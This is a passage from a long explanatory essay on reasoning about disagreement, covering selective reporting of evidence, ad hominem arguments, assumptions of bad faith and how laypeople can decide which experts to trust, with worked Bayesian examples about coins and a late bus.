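To get twice as close, they may need four times as many messages. But the limit on messages doesn't depend on how much they know, so two people with a lifetime of experience need no more messages than two people who have tossed a few coins.

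A reader raised this result against Dai, who replied that most people can't multiply three-digit numbers in their heads, let alone make the necessary deductions. Dai has the stronger argument about ordinary conversation. Aaronson's result limits how much people have to say, but they still have to work out what each other's messages imply. The matching coins example also shows that two people can agree after very few messages and still know less than they could.

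Aaronson's work offers a way to tell whether people are learning from each other. If your friend's opinion always ends up a little closer to yours but on the same side as before, you could have predicted which way you would disagree next. An ideal reasoner who could predict that would already have changed her mind. Aaronson compares the gradual convergence of two political opponents to haggling, where each side gives up a point in return for another. He contrasts this with mathematicians arguing at a blackboard, who may have swapped sides five minutes later because they are responding to the arguments and have no need to meet halfway.

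LessWrong readers have also argued about whether people's credences are worth discussing at all. In an essay about AI risk, Max Harms advised people to discuss ideas and not to focus on whether someone has the right posterior. One commenter objected that if someone thought they had a 62% chance of being murdered within a year, he would point out that murder is far too rare for that. He thought this would be reasonable even if he didn't fully understand how they had reached that number.

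The reply was that even here, you mainly care about the evidence. If you are sure that the person shares your prior, you can infer from their 62% that they have strong evidence you don't know about. If the ordinary risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, that evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 33,000 to justify their belief. A credible threat from a gang might be that strong, but a bad dream wouldn't be. So you should ask what has happened before you tell them about the murder rate.

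The reply also gave an example of two people with priors of 80% and 0.2%, who end up at 99% and 5% after seeing the same evidence. Both have treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of about 25, so they disagree because of their priors, and those are what they need to discuss. Two people can also reach the same conclusion by accident, if one has a higher prior and the other has stronger evidence.

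The first commenter answered that a large difference in posteriors usually comes from something worth discussing. Perhaps the person who expects to be murdered has had two best friends, one of whom was murdered, and has concluded that their own risk is about 50%. They might call this their prior, but they have misjudged how much one murder should affect their estimate. You would never have found the mistake if the number hadn't surprised you.

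Both commenters have a point, because credences and evidence are useful at different stages of a conversation. If you and your friend start by saying how likely you think it is that the last bus has gone, you will find out whether you disagree. If you say 80% and she says 30%, you should then tell each other what you have seen and what you would have thought without it. Even if you both say 50%, it may be worth comparing evidence when a mistake would be serious, since you might be in the same position as the people with the matching coins.

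The reply makes one major exception, for when you want to know how someone will behave. To predict whether your friend is about to give up and walk home, you need to know how likely she thinks it is that the bus has gone, however she arrived at that opinion.

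## When do a speaker's motives bear on their argument?

Jane and James could safely combine their evidence because each of them reported every flip. A speaker who wants you to reach a particular conclusion may report selectively, mentioning the facts that favour it and leaving out those that point the other way. She can do this without saying anything false, so you may have to think about her motives even if you only want to judge her evidence.

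### Five heads out of ten

Suppose a speaker has a coin like Jane and James's. It is either fair or biased to land heads 75% of the time, and you think there is a 20% chance that it is biased. She flips it ten times where you can't see, then truthfully tells you that five of the flips landed heads and says nothing about the other five.

You would be right to take her report at face value, as if you had seen five flips land heads yourself, if she had picked five flips in advance and would have told you the results whatever they were. Your credence should then rise to 65%, as Jane's did when she got five heads.

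Now suppose you know that she reports every head and hides every tail. The five flips she didn't mention must have been tails. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.5, or 1.5, and each tail has a ratio of 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5, so the ratio for all ten flips is

1.5⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.24

Your odds fall from 1:4 to about 0.06:1, or from 20% to about 6% credence. She says the same true thing in both cases.

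If you know how she chooses which results to report, you can work out all ten, including the ones she leaves out. Her report should then raise your credence only if it includes at least seven heads. She can mislead you only if you are wrong about how she chooses.

Often you won't know whether she picked five flips in advance or is hiding tails. Suppose you think the two are equally likely. If the coin is biased, the probability that she says "five heads" is 0.237 in the first case and 0.058 in the second, which averages 0.148. If the coin is fair, the figures are 0.031 and 0.246, which average 0.139. The likelihood ratio is about 1.07, so your credence that the coin is biased should rise only from 20% to 21%. The probability that she is hiding tails rises more, from 50% to 74%, because the coin is probably fair, and a fair coin is unlikely to land heads five times out of five.

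The example is a variant of one in Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), where a coin is equally likely to land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. A speaker flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips landed heads. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), Davis calculates that this report should raise your probability that the coin favors heads from 50% to 89% if the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, and lower it to 6% if she reports every heads and no tails.

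Yudkowsky says you should generally update on the fact that this speaker chose to say something, not just on what she said. He illustrates this with a game show with money behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host opens door 2, revealing an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room that you didn't pick, you should switch to door 3. If he would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, the other two doors are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when you have already picked the money, you should stay with door 1.

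### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky's companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, is about a speaker who chooses a conclusion before looking at any evidence. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and a clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A curious inquirer first lists all the signs on both boxes, then writes that B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

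The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion regardless, so his conclusion is evidence only of who paid him. You learn nothing from his belief, if he has one, but you can still learn from the blue stamp he cites.

You can also learn from how good a case the speaker makes. dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that it is hard to argue convincingly for many false claims, so a convincing argument is some evidence even if someone paid for it. In the coin example, a speaker who hides tails but never lies can't report nine heads unless there were nine.

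In a comment under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that your credence should rise with each point an arguer makes, since he might have had fewer, and drop sharply when he stops, because you then know that he has no more. Suppose the speaker with the coin lists her heads one at a time. When she reaches the fifth, you know that there were at least five. The probability of that is 0.98 if the coin is biased and 0.62 if it is fair, so your credence that it is biased should be 28%. If she then stops, it should drop to 6%.

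| What you know about the report of five heads | Credence that the coin is biased |
|---|---|
| She picked five flips in advance | 65% |
| She is listing all her heads and may have more | 28% |
| She either picked five flips in advance or hides tails, with equal probability | 21% |
| She has listed all her heads and stopped | 6% |

### When opposed speakers help

According to Yudkowsky, courts traditionally counter selective reporting by hearing from two biased sides, on the theory that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person. Either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court should see all of it.

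*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines this theory for speakers who can prove what they say but may withhold information. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is shrewd and knows enough about the subject and about what the speaker wants. In the coin example, if you know that there were ten flips and that the speaker wants you to think the coin is biased toward heads, you can count every flip she doesn't mention as a tail, so she gains nothing by hiding tails.

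A less shrewd or less well-informed listener may need to hear from competing speakers, and even that isn't always enough. Competition works best when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose you don't know how many flips there were, and you just add up whatever people tell you. One speaker reports five heads. Another, who saw the same flips and wants you to think the coin is fair, reports five tails. You will arrive at 6% without thinking about anyone's motives. But if both speakers wanted you to think the coin was biased, neither would mention the tails.

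Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise one of Milgrom and Roberts's results: all information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some speaker wants it known. They add an example in which competition does harm. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company lets patients find out whether its drug suits them, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%. If only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by withholding this information, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing.

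The outcome changes if each company can also reveal how well its rival's drug works. Each company then wants to reveal the weaknesses of the other's drug, so patients can learn about both. Courts are closer to this case than to the earlier one, since the defence can attack the prosecution's evidence as well as present its own, while advertisers who discuss only their own products are closer to the earlier case.

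Listening to more people won't help much if they all leave out the same things. Davis imagines a town where people punish anyone who reports too many facts that favour the rival party. Residents who want to tell the truth protect themselves by mentioning at least three facts that suit the town for every one that doesn't. None of them lies or means any harm, but a newcomer who trusts them will get a distorted picture. Davis concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind" and thinks it would help if people at least made clear how they were selecting facts.

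Yudkowsky warns against dismissing an argument just because the speaker selected it, which can easily become an excuse for ignoring anyone who disagrees with you. If you already care enough about a dispute to take sides, you probably know the best arguments for your own side. You therefore learn nothing new when an opponent leaves them out, but the facts she raises against your side still count. Caution matters most when you are hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side.

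### Attacks on the speaker

A speaker's motives can therefore change what her evidence is worth. Yet many textbooks say that it is a fallacy, called an ad hominem argument, to answer a claim by criticising the person who made it. The phrase once meant something milder. According to Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, it originally meant arguing from what your opponent had already conceded, and Locke still used it that way. Textbooks now usually distinguish three kinds of personal attack, which your friend at the bus stop might face:

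- An abusive ad hominem attacks her character or intelligence. She says that the last bus has gone, and you reply that she is a fool.
- A circumstantial ad hominem attacks her motives or bias. You reply that she only says so because she wants to share a taxi.
- A "you too" ad hominem, or *tu quoque*, accuses her of doing what she criticises. She says you should have left the party earlier, and you reply that she left no earlier herself.

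The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from. It is broader than the fallacious personal attack, which Wikipedia's *Ad hominem* classes as one form of it. Suppose your friend believes that the last bus leaves at 11.40 because she dreamt it. Her belief is no evidence for 11.40, so you should think that time as likely as you did before she spoke. If you think it less likely than that, you have treated a lack of support as evidence against the claim.

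The writer C. S. Lewis named a related habit "Bulverism", after an imaginary founder called Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that someone is wrong and goes straight to explaining how he came to be so silly. Futility Closet (2023) quotes Lewis's objection: "You must show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". Lewis compares this to checking a sum. You have to work through the sum yourself to find a mistake, because speculating about what answer the other person would like won't reveal one. If the sum is wrong, you can then look for a psychological cause.

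Lewis also thought that Bulverists confuse causes with reasons. All beliefs have causes, he wrote, but a reason is a special kind of cause. In a passage that a reader quotes under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis says a Bulverist tries to show that his opponent has causes and not reasons, while he himself has reasons and not causes. Your friend might want a taxi and also have read the timetable correctly, so establishing the first doesn't rule out the second.

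Lewis chose an example that suits his advice, as Yudkowsky did with algebra. The advice is harder to follow when a witness says she saw the accused at the scene, because she offers no argument to check, only her word.

### When is a personal attack fair?

The philosopher Douglas Walton thought that personal attacks are often reasonable. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) gives the example of a lawyer cross-examining a witness. The court relies on the witness to tell the truth, so a history of frequent lying is relevant. Walton suggests asking how good the evidence for the attack is, whether character matters in this kind of discussion, and how much the attacker concludes from it. An attack may justify giving the speaker's word less weight, but not rejecting his argument regardless of what other evidence supports it.

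In another of Walton's examples, a parent tells her child not to smoke because it is unhealthy, and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." The child would be wrong to conclude that the argument is worthless, because the parent might have good evidence of what smoking does to the lungs. But he may fairly ask whether she is sincere. She could reply that she has tried hard to stop and that nicotine is addictive. In that case, her smoking is, if anything, a further reason for him not to start.

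Accusations of inconsistency can also fail because the actions they compare aren't alike. A critic calls a hunter barbarous for killing animals for fun, and the hunter asks why she eats harmless cattle. Walton quotes the logician Augustus De Morgan's reply that the cases won't be parallel until we replace the person who eats meat with one who "turns butcher for amusement".

Hitchcock goes further than Walton and denies that the ad hominem fallacy exists. He says a fallacy must be a mistake in reasoning that people really make and that deceives others. He thinks most real attacks are either fair or not arguments. In one of his examples, from the Canadian parliament in 1970, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. A member who had bought the plane for the government replied that it could make the trip with the proper stops. Trudeau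 answered that it wouldn't need to stop if the member came along and breathed into the tank. Hitchcock considers this a joke that let Trudeau avoid admitting a mistake. It may have been bad behaviour, but Trudeau didn't infer anything from it. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, similarly sees no logical mistake in raising a provisional doubt about a speaker's good faith.

Hitchcock is probably right that few people say outright that a claim is false because the speaker is a drunk. But an attack on the speaker can still lead listeners to that conclusion, so it is worth knowing when the conclusion would be justified.

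The best test is whether the argument depends on the speaker's word or choice of facts, or only on steps that anyone can check. Suppose your friend wants to share a taxi, and argues that the last bus has gone because the timetable lists it at 11.40 and it is now 11.52. You can read the timetable and the clock yourself, so her motive has no bearing on either. If she says she saw the bus leave before you arrived, you are relying on her word, so it is fair to consider her motive. Her motive also matters if everything she told you was true and easy to check, but she didn't mention that the electronic board shows buses running fifteen minutes late.

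By this test, a speaker's motives can bear on almost any argument from evidence, but never on whether a complete proof is valid, because nothing you could learn later would make the proof invalid. Once you suspect your friend of leaving something out, though, you can look at the board, and then you no longer need to think about the taxi.

### Attacks on scientists

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested how much personal attacks influence people. Participants read a series of scientific claims, each attributed to a named scientist. The claims were invented or obscure, so that participants wouldn't already have firm opinions. In one, a Dr Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Each participant saw six claims alone and six followed by a criticism, along with twelve others meant to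 disguise the purpose of the study. They rated their attitude to the truth of each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose).

The first experiment had 439 students and the second had 199 American adults. The table compares the average rating of a claim presented with each criticism to the average rating of the same claim alone. A negative number means people found the claim less convincing with the criticism.

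| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The research had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist has a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
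| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

In both experiments, the effects of the first four criticisms didn't differ significantly from one another, and the last two had no significant effect. Knowing that a company had paid Dr Martinez harmed his claim about as much as knowing that he had no control group. Barnes and colleagues had expected fabrication in the same research to do the most damage, followed by a flaw in the research, and purely personal attacks to do less.

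The participants may not have committed a fallacy, because they had no data to look at and couldn't repeat the research, so they depended on the scientist's word. A paid consultant might report only the results that suit the company, which is a good reason to be less confident in what he says. The experiments don't show whether people would still discount his claims if they could check his evidence.

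The participants' indifference to competence is harder to defend. If many of Dr Martinez's colleagues think he is sloppy, his results are less likely to be right, even if he is honest. Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on a person's integrity may damage trust more than attacks on ability. That might explain the ratings, but a careless mistake can leave you with the same false belief as a lie.

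People can be influenced by personal attacks even when they disapprove of them. Garssen reports in *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks* that people judging discussions consistently call clear cases of personal abuse unreasonable. Accusing someone of a conflict of interest may be more persuasive because it doesn't look like abuse and is sometimes fair.

### Should you assume bad faith?

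In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), Davis rejects the common advice to assume good faith in a discussion. He uses Wikipedia's definition, by which someone acts in bad faith if they pretend to have one set of feelings while acting on another. A soldier who waves a white flag and then opens fire is acting in bad faith, but a soldier in uniform who simply shoots at you isn't, because he is doing what he appears to be doing.

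Davis thinks hidden motives are everywhere. He says people evolved to believe what it benefited their ancestors to believe, and that "the most persuasive lie is the one you believe yourself". He also points out that some disagreements end easily. If you think a concert is on Thursday and your friend has just read on the website that it is on Friday, you change your mind at once. If the two of you get different answers to a physics problem, you each lose confidence until you find the mistake. Most disagreements that people care about don't end this way, and Davis infers that the people involved want something besides the right answer.

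Davis argues that the difference between bad faith and honest bias seldom matters to a listener. If someone tells you that a green apple is red, you end up with the same false belief whether she is lying or wearing rose-coloured glasses. In both cases, what she says doesn't depend on the colour of the apple. The one practical difference he accepts is that a biased person will often give in to a good enough argument, while a liar will invent more lies to protect the first.

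He recommends two ways of dealing with hidden motives. You can answer what people say and treat their intentions as off-topic, or you can discuss motives openly, which he calls "full-contact psychoanalysis". The second takes more skill, so he would save it for someone who refuses to engage. He thinks you should then name a specific motive. For example, when someone changes the subject, you could say you think they don't want to be pinned down. They can then answer you or offer another explanation, whereas a general charge of bad faith leaves them nothing to discuss except their own virtue.

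Davis gives an example in which talking about motives would help. You run an environmental group and want to stop him from expanding his factory onto some wetlands. The regulator is allowed to protect birds but not wetlands, so you argue that a gas from the factory makes birds sad, and he argues that it makes them happy. Neither of you cares much about the gas. If you both admitted that you were really fighting over the wetlands, you might find a compromise, and other people would have a better chance of learning what the gas does to birds.

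Several readers criticised the essay in reviews posted under it, and one objected that Davis had redefined "bad faith". People who accuse someone of bad faith may mean that they disapprove of how the person is behaving and want to leave the conversation, but Davis never examines what they mean. This weakens his argument against the usual advice to assume good faith. Bad faith is certainly common if it includes unconscious bias, but people who give that advice may only be asking you not to assume deliberate deceit. Another reader replied that it is still good advice to say something more specific than "bad faith", whatever people mean by it.

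A different reviewer thought Davis had overlooked the purpose of the usual advice to assume good faith. People in a conflict tend to exaggerate each other's faults, and each accusation makes the next one more likely. Assuming good faith can interrupt this cycle. The reviewer said it needn't require a false belief, because you can just keep in mind that you may have misunderstood the other person or misjudged their motives.

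The same dispute had come up six years earlier in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, a 2017 post by the blogger Benquo. It quotes Nate Soares, who thought that in small, high-trust communities, the expectation that others mean well is a valuable public good, and that people damage it when they attack each other's intentions. Benquo replied that an organisation can mislead people without ever meaning to. It might test one advertisement after another and keep whichever attracts the most customers, whether or not it is true. A commenter answered that accusations of bad faith are tempting because people can make them on very little evidence, and took this as a reason to prefer questions about facts to questions about intent.

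Davis's inference from stubborn disagreements is also weaker than he suggests. One reviewer pointed out that people may disagree because they have different priors. They may also have evidence that would take years to explain, or be unable to work out what each other's opinions imply. A long argument is therefore some evidence of a hidden motive, but not enough to tell you whether the motive is yours or the other person's.

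Davis's practical advice doesn't depend on how common hidden motives are. If your friend insists the last bus has gone and you suspect she just wants company in a taxi, you can start by checking the timetable together. If she won't look, you could ask whether she would rather take a taxi anyway. If she says yes, you can talk about the fare.

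## What should you do when you cannot judge the argument yourself?

You and your friend can settle an argument about the last bus by checking the timetable because you can both read one. Many questions are harder to check. If a doctor tells you that your irregular heartbeat is harmless and shows you the trace from the monitor, you may not know how to read it.

The advice to study arguments rather than speakers works only if you find arguments for true claims more convincing than arguments for false ones. Suppose you give a claim a credence of 50% and then read an argument for it. If such arguments convince you 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% when it is false, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise your credence to 75%. If arguments for false claims convince you 80% of the time instead, your credence should rise only to 53%. If they convince you as often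 as arguments for true claims, it shouldn't rise at all. When you can't judge an argument, the speaker's belief is still evidence even after you've read the argument, so you have to ask whom to trust.

### Reasons to trust someone else's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that the beliefs can still be rational. If you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe it too, even if you couldn't understand the expert's reasons. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

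Hardwig doesn't count your reasons for thinking an expert has evidence as evidence for the expert's claim. He says that learning the expert has evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the claim. That is true of the case as the expert sees it, but your own confidence in the claim should still rise, because experts are more likely to believe a claim if it is true. He admits that the dispute depends on what we mean by "evidence", and most of his argument holds whether or not your reasons count as evidence.

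Hardwig also concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. You can put an objection to an expert, but only she and her colleagues can tell whether it is good. If they reject it, you may have to accept their verdict even though the objection "still seems good" to you. You can reasonably refuse to defer if you have reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting her colleagues. Hardwig thinks such personal criticisms matter more when a layman talks to an expert than when experts talk to each other, because experts can test a biased colleague's arguments.

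Experts depend on one another as well. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed it spent about 60 more. Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team got a given number in the paper. Hardwig adds that most footnotes citing other research are appeals to authority. So even a reader who wanted to consider only the support for a claim would soon have to take someone's word for part of that support.

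### Huemer's case against critical thinking

Michael Huemer goes further. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (Huemer, 2005), he compares three ways to approach a public controversy. Credulity means adopting the view of most experts, and skepticism means suspending judgement at once. Critical thinking means assessing the arguments yourself and giving no extra weight to the fact that an expert accepts them, which is close to the strong thesis. Huemer argues that critical thinking is almost never the best of the three for an ordinary person. His argument has four main premises:

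1. The best strategy is the one that does most to give you true beliefs and spare you false ones.
2. Experts are more reliable than you are, because they are intelligent, well informed and have spent longer on the question.
3. If the experts agree, you do best to accept their view.
4. If they don't, you do best to suspend judgement.

The best reply to the first premise is that people think for themselves for other reasons too. In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya ties the value of thinking for yourself to forming a "critical identity". You might also want to understand why something is true. Huemer answers that experts' beliefs are more likely than yours to be reasonable and to amount to knowledge, but he doesn't discuss understanding. Still, anyone who gives these replies concedes that you may end up with more false beliefs.

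Huemer supports the second premise by comparing people to instruments. If one device is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and you can use only one, you should use the first, even if the second is your own eyes. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, replies that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices, or even than chance, and that they have much the same biases. If he is right, that weakens the case for trusting experts without giving you more reason to trust yourself. Huemer accepts that critical thinking may be best if the experts are more biased than ordinary people, and notes that intelligence can make bias worse.

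To support the third premise, Huemer considers what could happen if you studied a question on which the experts agree. If you came to agree with them, you would have gained nothing. If you came to disagree, you would probably be wrong, and if you couldn't decide, you would probably have missed a truth. But you can combine your judgement with theirs. Suppose the experts' shared view is right 80% of the time and yours 60%, your mistakes are unrelated to theirs, and you started with 50% credence in their answer. Your credence should then be 86% if you agree with them and 73% if you don't. You should favour their answer either way, but the difference could matter if they recommended a risky operation and you would have it only if you were at least 80% sure you needed it. Huemer answers that people give too much weight to their own impressions, so the small gain isn't worth the risk.

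The fourth premise is the weakest. Huemer reasons that if experts can't settle a question such as gun control, you are unlikely to do better. But some of the experts may be more reliable than others, and you may be able to find out which. Suspending judgement is also little help when you have to vote on gun control or choose between two surgeons. Ritola (2012) argues in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible* that reasonable trust in authorities itself requires critical thinking.

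Huemer also gives the example of a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studies a difficult ethical question as carefully as he can, and tells you his conclusion. You probably wouldn't adopt it on his word. Huemer asks why critical thinking should convince the student if his use of it isn't reliable enough to convince you. A teacher could answer that students need practice in judging arguments, and that she never told them to be confident in their first results.

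Most philosophers recommend critical thinking, so a reader who defers to them would have to reject Huemer's conclusion. He replies that he is writing for philosophers, who can't settle the question by asking what philosophers think, because somebody has to judge the arguments before anybody else can defer.

### Two experts who disagree

Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers five kinds of evidence:

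- the arguments that each expert gives for her view and against her rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their ability, including the credentials they have awarded them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices can't directly judge most of an expert's argument, because it depends on statements that only experts can check. Goldman thinks they can still learn something from how she argues. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every point her rival makes, and the rival never offers one to hers, a novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound but can infer that she probably knows more about the question, and so is more likely to be right. Quick, smooth answers may also be a good sign, since she has perhaps considered the objections before.

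This evidence can easily mislead you. Goldman warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can sound better informed than they are, and that a confident manner is least informative where people pay for it, as they do in court. Having an answer to everything is also weak evidence if you can't tell good answers from bad ones. Levy (2022) objects more broadly in *Do your own research!* that impostors can easily mimic the signs of expertise that philosophers like Goldman recommend.

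Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. The companies' reports may still have been right, because companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. But you learn less from a favourable conclusion if the sponsor's reports are almost always favourable. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts she might ask will share it too.

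Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Even if only experts can judge an answer when it is given, a novice may be able to check later whether it was right. Few people could work out now whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, you don't need to understand air conditioning to notice that yours works again after an engineer's visit. The engineer could have tried so many things that she is unlikely to have fixed it by guessing.

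Once you have found real experts this way, you have reason to trust the people they train and recommend. Credentials are therefore better evidence of expertise in a field whose successes outsiders can see. Levy cites research in which experts on politics and economics predicted events no better than other people did. He accepts that a person's field is much harder to fake than the other signs of expertise, so it makes sense to ask whether people in that field quickly find out when they are wrong.

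### When more experts add nothing

Just counting the experts on each side can mislead a novice. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as he is, but once you know his opinion, you learn nothing from theirs.

The likelihood ratio for two experts who both believe a claim is the ratio for the first expert's belief, multiplied by

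P(second believes | first believes, claim true) / P(second believes | first believes, claim false)

If the second expert is as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, this fraction is 1, and her agreement adds no evidence for the claim. Goldman calls someone like this a non-discriminating reflector. She could adopt only 40% of the first expert's opinions and still be one, if she is no more likely to adopt his true opinions than his false ones.

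Suppose your credence in a claim is 50%, and an expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Learning that he believes the claim has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises your credence to 80%. The table shows how your credence changes when you learn that someone else agrees with him.

| Who else believes the claim | Further likelihood ratio | Your credence |
|---|---|---|
| A follower who believes whatever he believes | 1 | 80% |
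| Someone who adopts 40% of his opinions, true or false | 1 | 80% |
| A colleague who checks his reasoning, and agrees with 90% of his true conclusions and 60% of his false ones | 1.5 | 86% |
| An equally reliable expert who studied the question separately | 4 | 94% |

Suppose the expert and a hundred of his followers believe the claim, but two equally reliable experts have separately concluded that it is false. The first group counts once, with a ratio of 4, and each of the other two experts has a ratio of 1/4. Your credence should be 20%, even though 101 people believe the claim and only two reject it. Goldman says he wouldn't trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists outnumbered the scientists, because he assumes creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

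The philosopher John Pollock objected that without evidence either way, you should assume that one expert's opinion doesn't affect another's, so you can count experts after all. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they don't influence each other. Goldman's argument is stronger, since most experts have had teachers and read the same journals.

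A more serious difficulty is that followers may choose their leader well. Suppose half of all experts are as reliable as the one in the table, and the other half are no better than a coin toss. If you know only that one of them believes a claim, your credence should be 65%. If you then learn that he has a follower, and that 90% of the experts who attract such followers are reliable, it should rise to 77%. Even if the follower has never thought about the claim, her choice of expert is evidence that he is reliable. This doesn't contradict Goldman's mathematics, because such a follower is more likely to agree with the expert when he is right than when he is wrong. But you can't ignore people just because they have deferred to someone.

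Novices who follow Goldman's advice also need to know who relied on whom, which is often hard to find out. He thinks the number of experts on each side may be a good guide when almost all of them agree and you have reason to expect them to criticise one another, as scientists usually do. When the experts are more evenly divided, he thinks going with the majority would often be a mistake.

### When every theory seems proved

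In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes being unable to judge an argument. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's proposed new history of the ancient world. It seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had ever been fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds.

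He escaped by reading other unorthodox authors. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood couldn't have been a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit and a lost Ice Age civilisation all at once. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If someone now offers him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

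Alexander calls sticking to your prior the correct Bayesian response, because an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones. His experiment with rival authors is a good way to find out whether you are in that position. But he also says he will refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument is right, which goes further than sticking to your prior. If you thought there was a 2% chance that the historians were wrong, you should still think so.

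He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks most people would usually do better not to act on an argument just because they can't refute it. Otherwise any politician or dishonest salesman could talk them into anything. One reader replied that a lot of nonsense is easy to expose. She had looked through an 1880 book of herbal medicine and learned in thirty seconds online that most of the treatments were poisonous. Another reader answered that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as sure of their judgement and thought global warming was a hoax.

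If everyone followed Alexander's policy, people would keep whatever beliefs they started with. He points out that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. The harm would be greatest if experts followed the policy too. An archaeologist who never let an argument change her mind would only be repeating her teachers, so by Goldman's reasoning, her agreement with them would be no evidence that they were right. Alexander can reasonably defer to archaeologists only because they don't treat arguments about archaeology as he does. He is glad that some people never learn this kind of helplessness, since only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

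### Doing your own research

People who distrust experts often tell others to do their own research, and Levy thinks many of them do it themselves. For example, some online groups that opposed masks during the Covid-19 pandemic held tutorials on analysing the raw data. He argues that this is partly how they came to be wrong. To compare rival accounts, a layman needs skills that even an expert from a neighbouring field may lack. Levy concludes that you will rarely do better by relying on yourself than by deferring to the authorities, even if they are unreliable.

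He approves of what he calls shallow research, in which you read reliable sources written for non-experts to find out whom to trust. He also thinks deeper research can help you understand a subject, as long as you treat it like a school science experiment. A pupil whose measurements contradict Hooke's law should conclude that she has made a mistake, though she may still learn a lot about springs. Likewise, you should expect to meet arguments against the experts that you can't answer, and not lose confidence when you do. You should start to worry only after many different failures to confirm the experts' view.

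Levy admits that laypeople sometimes improve on the experts. AIDS activists learned enough virology to get researchers to listen to them, and their influence led the research to cover more of the people who had the disease. His advice also works only if you defer to the right people. In the Soviet Union, scientific institutions promoted Trofim Lysenko's false theories for political reasons, with disastrous results for farming. A citizen who followed Levy's advice would have gone on believing those theories. Levy accepts that we can't identify reliable authorities on our own and have to rely on other institutions to vouch for them. He concedes that this begs the question against anyone who also doubts those institutions.

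Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, point out that people often use the slogan to win arguments. Someone asked to support a claim can answer "do your own research", which sounds like respect for evidence but lets them avoid giving any. The slogan isn't essential to unorthodox theories, however. Velikovsky told his admirers to defer to him rather than do their own research.

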